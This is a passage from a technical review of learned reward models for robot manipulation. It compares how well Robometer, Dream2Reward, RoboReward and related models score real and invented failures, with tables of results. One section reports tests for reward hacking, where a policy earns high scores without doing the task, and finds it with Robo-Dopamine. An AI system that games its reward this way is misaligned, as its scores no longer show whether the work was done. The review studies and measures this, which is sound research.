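An automatic check discards examples whose score doesn't fit the video. Of the 45,072 examples in the training set, 7,337 come from RoboArena, a project in which people run various policies on real robots and score the results, so these examples include real failures. The rest come from successful demonstrations.

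The table shows the average distance between the predicted and correct scores for a model with 4 billion parameters. People checked every example in the test set.

| Training data | Error on the whole test set | Error on RoboArena runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No early endings | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No early endings or wrong instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The invented failures greatly reduced the error on the whole test set but made no meaningful difference on RoboArena. Outside RoboArena, the test set's failures were also made from successes, by changing the instruction or ending the run early, so the model improved on the kinds of failure it had trained on. The RoboArena result doesn't show that invented failures are useless for judging real ones, because all three versions had also trained on thousands of real RoboArena runs. Lee and colleagues argue that those runs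 cover a single type of robot and that the invented examples extend the model to others.

A larger version of the model also worked as a reward on a real robot arm in scenes it had not trained on. Practice raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer, over 20 trials each. With a person giving the rewards, success reached 75% and 90%.

### Comparisons with recorded failures

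Real failures are hard to use as training data because they have no obvious progress label. If a robot carries a mug most of the way and then drops it, the right label could be 0.8, 0 or something in between. It is much easier to decide that this run was worse than a successful one. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) build their reward model in *ROBOMETER* on such comparisons.

Robometer learns ordinary progress labels from successful runs. It also learns to predict which of two videos better follows the instruction, using the same kind of loss as GAIL's discriminator. Each pair contrasts a success with a recorded failure at the same task, two videos of different tasks, or a video with a rewound version of itself. Both videos in a pair have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

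The training set has just over a million recordings. About 140,000 come from collections that mix successes and failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated.

Liang and colleagues measured how well the final scores ranked attempts by quality, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. For the simulated tasks, they trained separate models on 1,709 successful demonstrations, adding 1,929 failures for the last row. For the real scenes, they used the full training set, with or without its failures.

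| Training signal | New simulated tasks | New real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| With invented comparisons | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| With recorded failures as well | 0.92 | 0.64 |

The simulated failures came from replaying demonstrations with noise added to the actions. Unlike adding noise to recorded states, as VINS does, this produces only situations the robot can reach. But the test failures came from the same procedure, so the jump to 0.92 probably overstates the benefit. In the real scenes, the invented comparisons added 0.23 and the recorded failures a further 0.10.

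A separate test removed one kind of pair at a time from the full set. In the real scenes, the ranking score fell from 0.64 to 0.48 without rewound videos, to 0.56 without different-task pairs and to 0.59 without pairs that contrast runs of different quality. This is the best evidence that invented failures help a critic judge real ones, and can help more than a large collection of recorded failures.

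Robometer also did well as a reward for practice, raising a real arm's success at taking a bowl out of a dish rack from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes, while RoboReward raised it to 55%. Liang and colleagues report that RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, even though its training included wrong instructions. They caution that Robometer may also misjudge failures that are rare, subtle or specific to one task.

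### Scoring the change instead of the stage

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, use no failures at all, real or invented. They learn what normally happens next in a successful run and score how closely the robot's own next half-second matches it:

1. An image encoder turns each video frame into a vector.
2. A flow model takes the latest four frames and the instruction, and predicts the vector half a second later in a successful run. Subtracting the current vector gives the expected change v.
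3. Half a second later, the same subtraction with the real frame gives the observed change u.
4. The score compares the direction and length of the two changes:

score = m · cos(u, v) − 0.3 · (1 − m)

Here m is the shorter length divided by the longer, and cos(u, v) is 1 for changes in the same direction, 0 for changes at right angles and −1 for opposite changes. A perfect match scores 1. A change in the right direction but half as long scores 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. If nothing moves, the score is −0.3, and an exact reversal scores −1. If the gripper rises without the mug, the image lacks the mug's upward movement, so the score should fall even though the arm moves as it would in a success.

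Counting frames doesn't help a model with this task. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues measured how much information each model's score gave about elapsed time on rated RoboArena runs from 40 tasks. On this measure, where 0 means the score gives no information about time, Dream2Reward got 0.011 and Robometer got 0.083.

They also tested whether the average score separates successes from failures on four real tasks. The chance that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure was 95% for Dream2Reward, 93% for Robometer and 41% for Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model fine-tuned to score progress. A serious weakness of the test is that 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures were runs by a policy. A score that only separated human demonstrations from policy runs, and was otherwise random, would have reached 93%.

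### Tests against reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high scores without doing the task. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues looked for it by training policies from scratch in simulation to close a drawer and a microwave, using each reward model as the source of reward. Training ran for 300,000 steps, with five random seeds.

Policies trained with Dream2Reward learned to succeed almost every time on both tasks, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine learned neither. On the microwave task, the researchers scaled both models' rewards from 0 to 1 and compared them with the true success rate over the last quarter of training. The gap was 0.001 for Dream2Reward and 0.222 for Robo-Dopamine. In the 20% of evaluations to which each model gave its highest rewards, the success rate was 100% with Dream2Reward and 0.5% with Robo-Dopamine.

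The result shows that policies did not exploit Dream2Reward on these two tasks, but both tasks are simple closing movements. Once a policy succeeds every time, almost any sensible reward will also be high. Robo-Dopamine was a weak baseline, since it had ranked failures above successes on the real robot. Robometer, the stronger baseline, was not rerun under the same conditions.

### The case for real failures

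Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that good reward models need recordings of robots behaving badly. They tested ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL, which uses a general vision-language model to score shuffled video frames. The data covered 723 RoboArena tasks, each with two to six runs that a person had scored from 0 to 100. Accuracy was the share of pairs of runs that the model and the person ranked in the same order, so guessing would give 0.5.

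The three models reached an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.77 on picking up and placing objects. Accuracy fell to the low or mid 0.60s on turning objects and pouring, and to 0.52 to 0.62 on using tools. In videos of a lid knocking into a bowl and of nuts spilling beside a plate, the scores kept rising through the accident.

These figures may somewhat understate ReWiND's ability. Tian and colleagues trained it on Open X-Embodiment alone, and its developers had already found that it ranked attempts poorly without local demonstrations. A pair with human scores of 10 and 15 also counts as much as a pair with 0 and 100, so some of the drop on harder tasks could come from pairs with closer scores. Neither point explains why the model's scores rose during an obvious spill.

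They object to invented failures mainly because altered successes don't represent the failures that arise when a policy reacts to its own mistakes. For example, a gripper might close beside the mug, lift nothing, and carry on to the hook. Rewinding, cutting or relabelling a successful video can't produce this run, because every frame comes from a success. These methods teach a critic to lower its score when familiar events happen in the wrong order, stop early or don't fit the instruction, but they add no images of an empty gripper at the hook.

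### Failures in the prompt

To test whether real failures help, Tian and colleagues added them to GVL's prompt, which required no retraining. They compared three additions:

- Written descriptions of common failures at the task, summarised from the human evaluators' comments, brought little or no improvement.
- Descriptions with video frames of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as placing and pushing objects, where failures are easy to see. They did not help on the hardest tasks.
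- Descriptions, frames and a score for each frame raised accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

People had scored only whole runs, so the scores for individual frames had to come from the model. For a pair of runs, the researchers asked the model for frame scores ten times and kept a set that ranked the two runs the same way the person had. They then used the scores for the worse run as the example in the prompt.

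The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so they show the value of failures on those tasks, not of a large general collection. They also gave the model more information about each task, so part of the gain may not depend on the examples being failures. The weak effect of written descriptions is still informative, because the model could be told that spilling is bad and not lower its score when the nuts spilled.

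### Whether successes are enough

Dream2Reward addresses part of this argument. It penalises an empty gripper without having trained on one, because it compares the robot's movement with a successful movement instead of recognising a failure. On the poorly rated RoboArena runs, it scored 74.5% of steps below its own median score for the task, compared with 41.3% for Robometer, which had trained on many failures.

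However, its expected change is a prediction and can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. If the mug is lying on the floor, few successful recordings show what should happen next. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues prove that an error of size ε in the expected change alters the score by at most 3.3ε/ℓ, where ℓ is the minimum length of the expected change. An error of a tenth of that length therefore shifts the score by at most 0.33. The proof doesn't limit how large ε is away from the data. Their model learned from large collections of human and robot videos, and they did not test a version trained on a handful of recordings.

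This method is also poorly suited to the failures that Tian and colleagues found hardest. If a few nuts miss the plate while the rest land on it, most of the image changes just as it would in a success, so the score may barely fall. Nobody has reported Dream2Reward's accuracy on Tian and colleagues' ranking test, broken down by type of task.

Tian and colleagues also point out that developers of a critic trained only on successes can't measure how often it rewards failures unless they have failures to test it on. The Dream2Reward team used 166 failed runs for this. A team with ten successful mug recordings could train such a critic, but would still have to let the robot fail a few times to check its scores.

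### From a score to an action gradient

ReWiND, RoboReward, Robometer and Dream2Reward score images, and none takes the robot's command as an input. They can score a run after it has happened, but they have no action gradient of their own. To rank proposed actions or supply a gradient, they would need a model that predicts what each action leads to, like the one in VINS.

Dream2Reward is the most natural model to take a gradient through, because its score depends smoothly on the change between two image vectors. ReWiND and Robometer also output continuous scores. RoboReward gives one whole number for a complete run, so it provides no usable gradient for a single command. Following a gradient through image features would risk the problem Kang and colleagues found with altered digits, where the gradient led to unfamiliar images that still got extreme predictions.

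The other route is to label data with the reward model and train a separate critic that takes actions as input. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues did this on their four real tasks. For each task, they fine-tuned a flow policy on 50 human demonstrations and ran it 50 times. A reward model labelled every step of these 100 recordings, IQL trained a critic on the labels, and QGF steered the policy with the critic's gradient. The table gives success rates over 200 trials per method.

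| Source of the critic's rewards | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| No critic (policy alone) | 17.0 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 22.5 |
| Robometer | 28.0 |
| Dream2Reward | 34.5 |

Dream2Reward's labels doubled the policy's success rate, a gain well beyond what chance would explain. Dream2Reward was also ahead of Robometer on all four tasks. But its lead was 6.5 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is uncertain which of the two is better.

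Half of the recordings used to train the critic that supplied the gradient were the policy's own runs, most of them failures, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment with 40 runs per task. Yang and colleagues labelled each run only as a success or a failure, which takes almost no extra work when a person is already resetting the scene. The Dream2Reward experiment did not include a critic trained on such labels, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reward model and how much from the failed runs.
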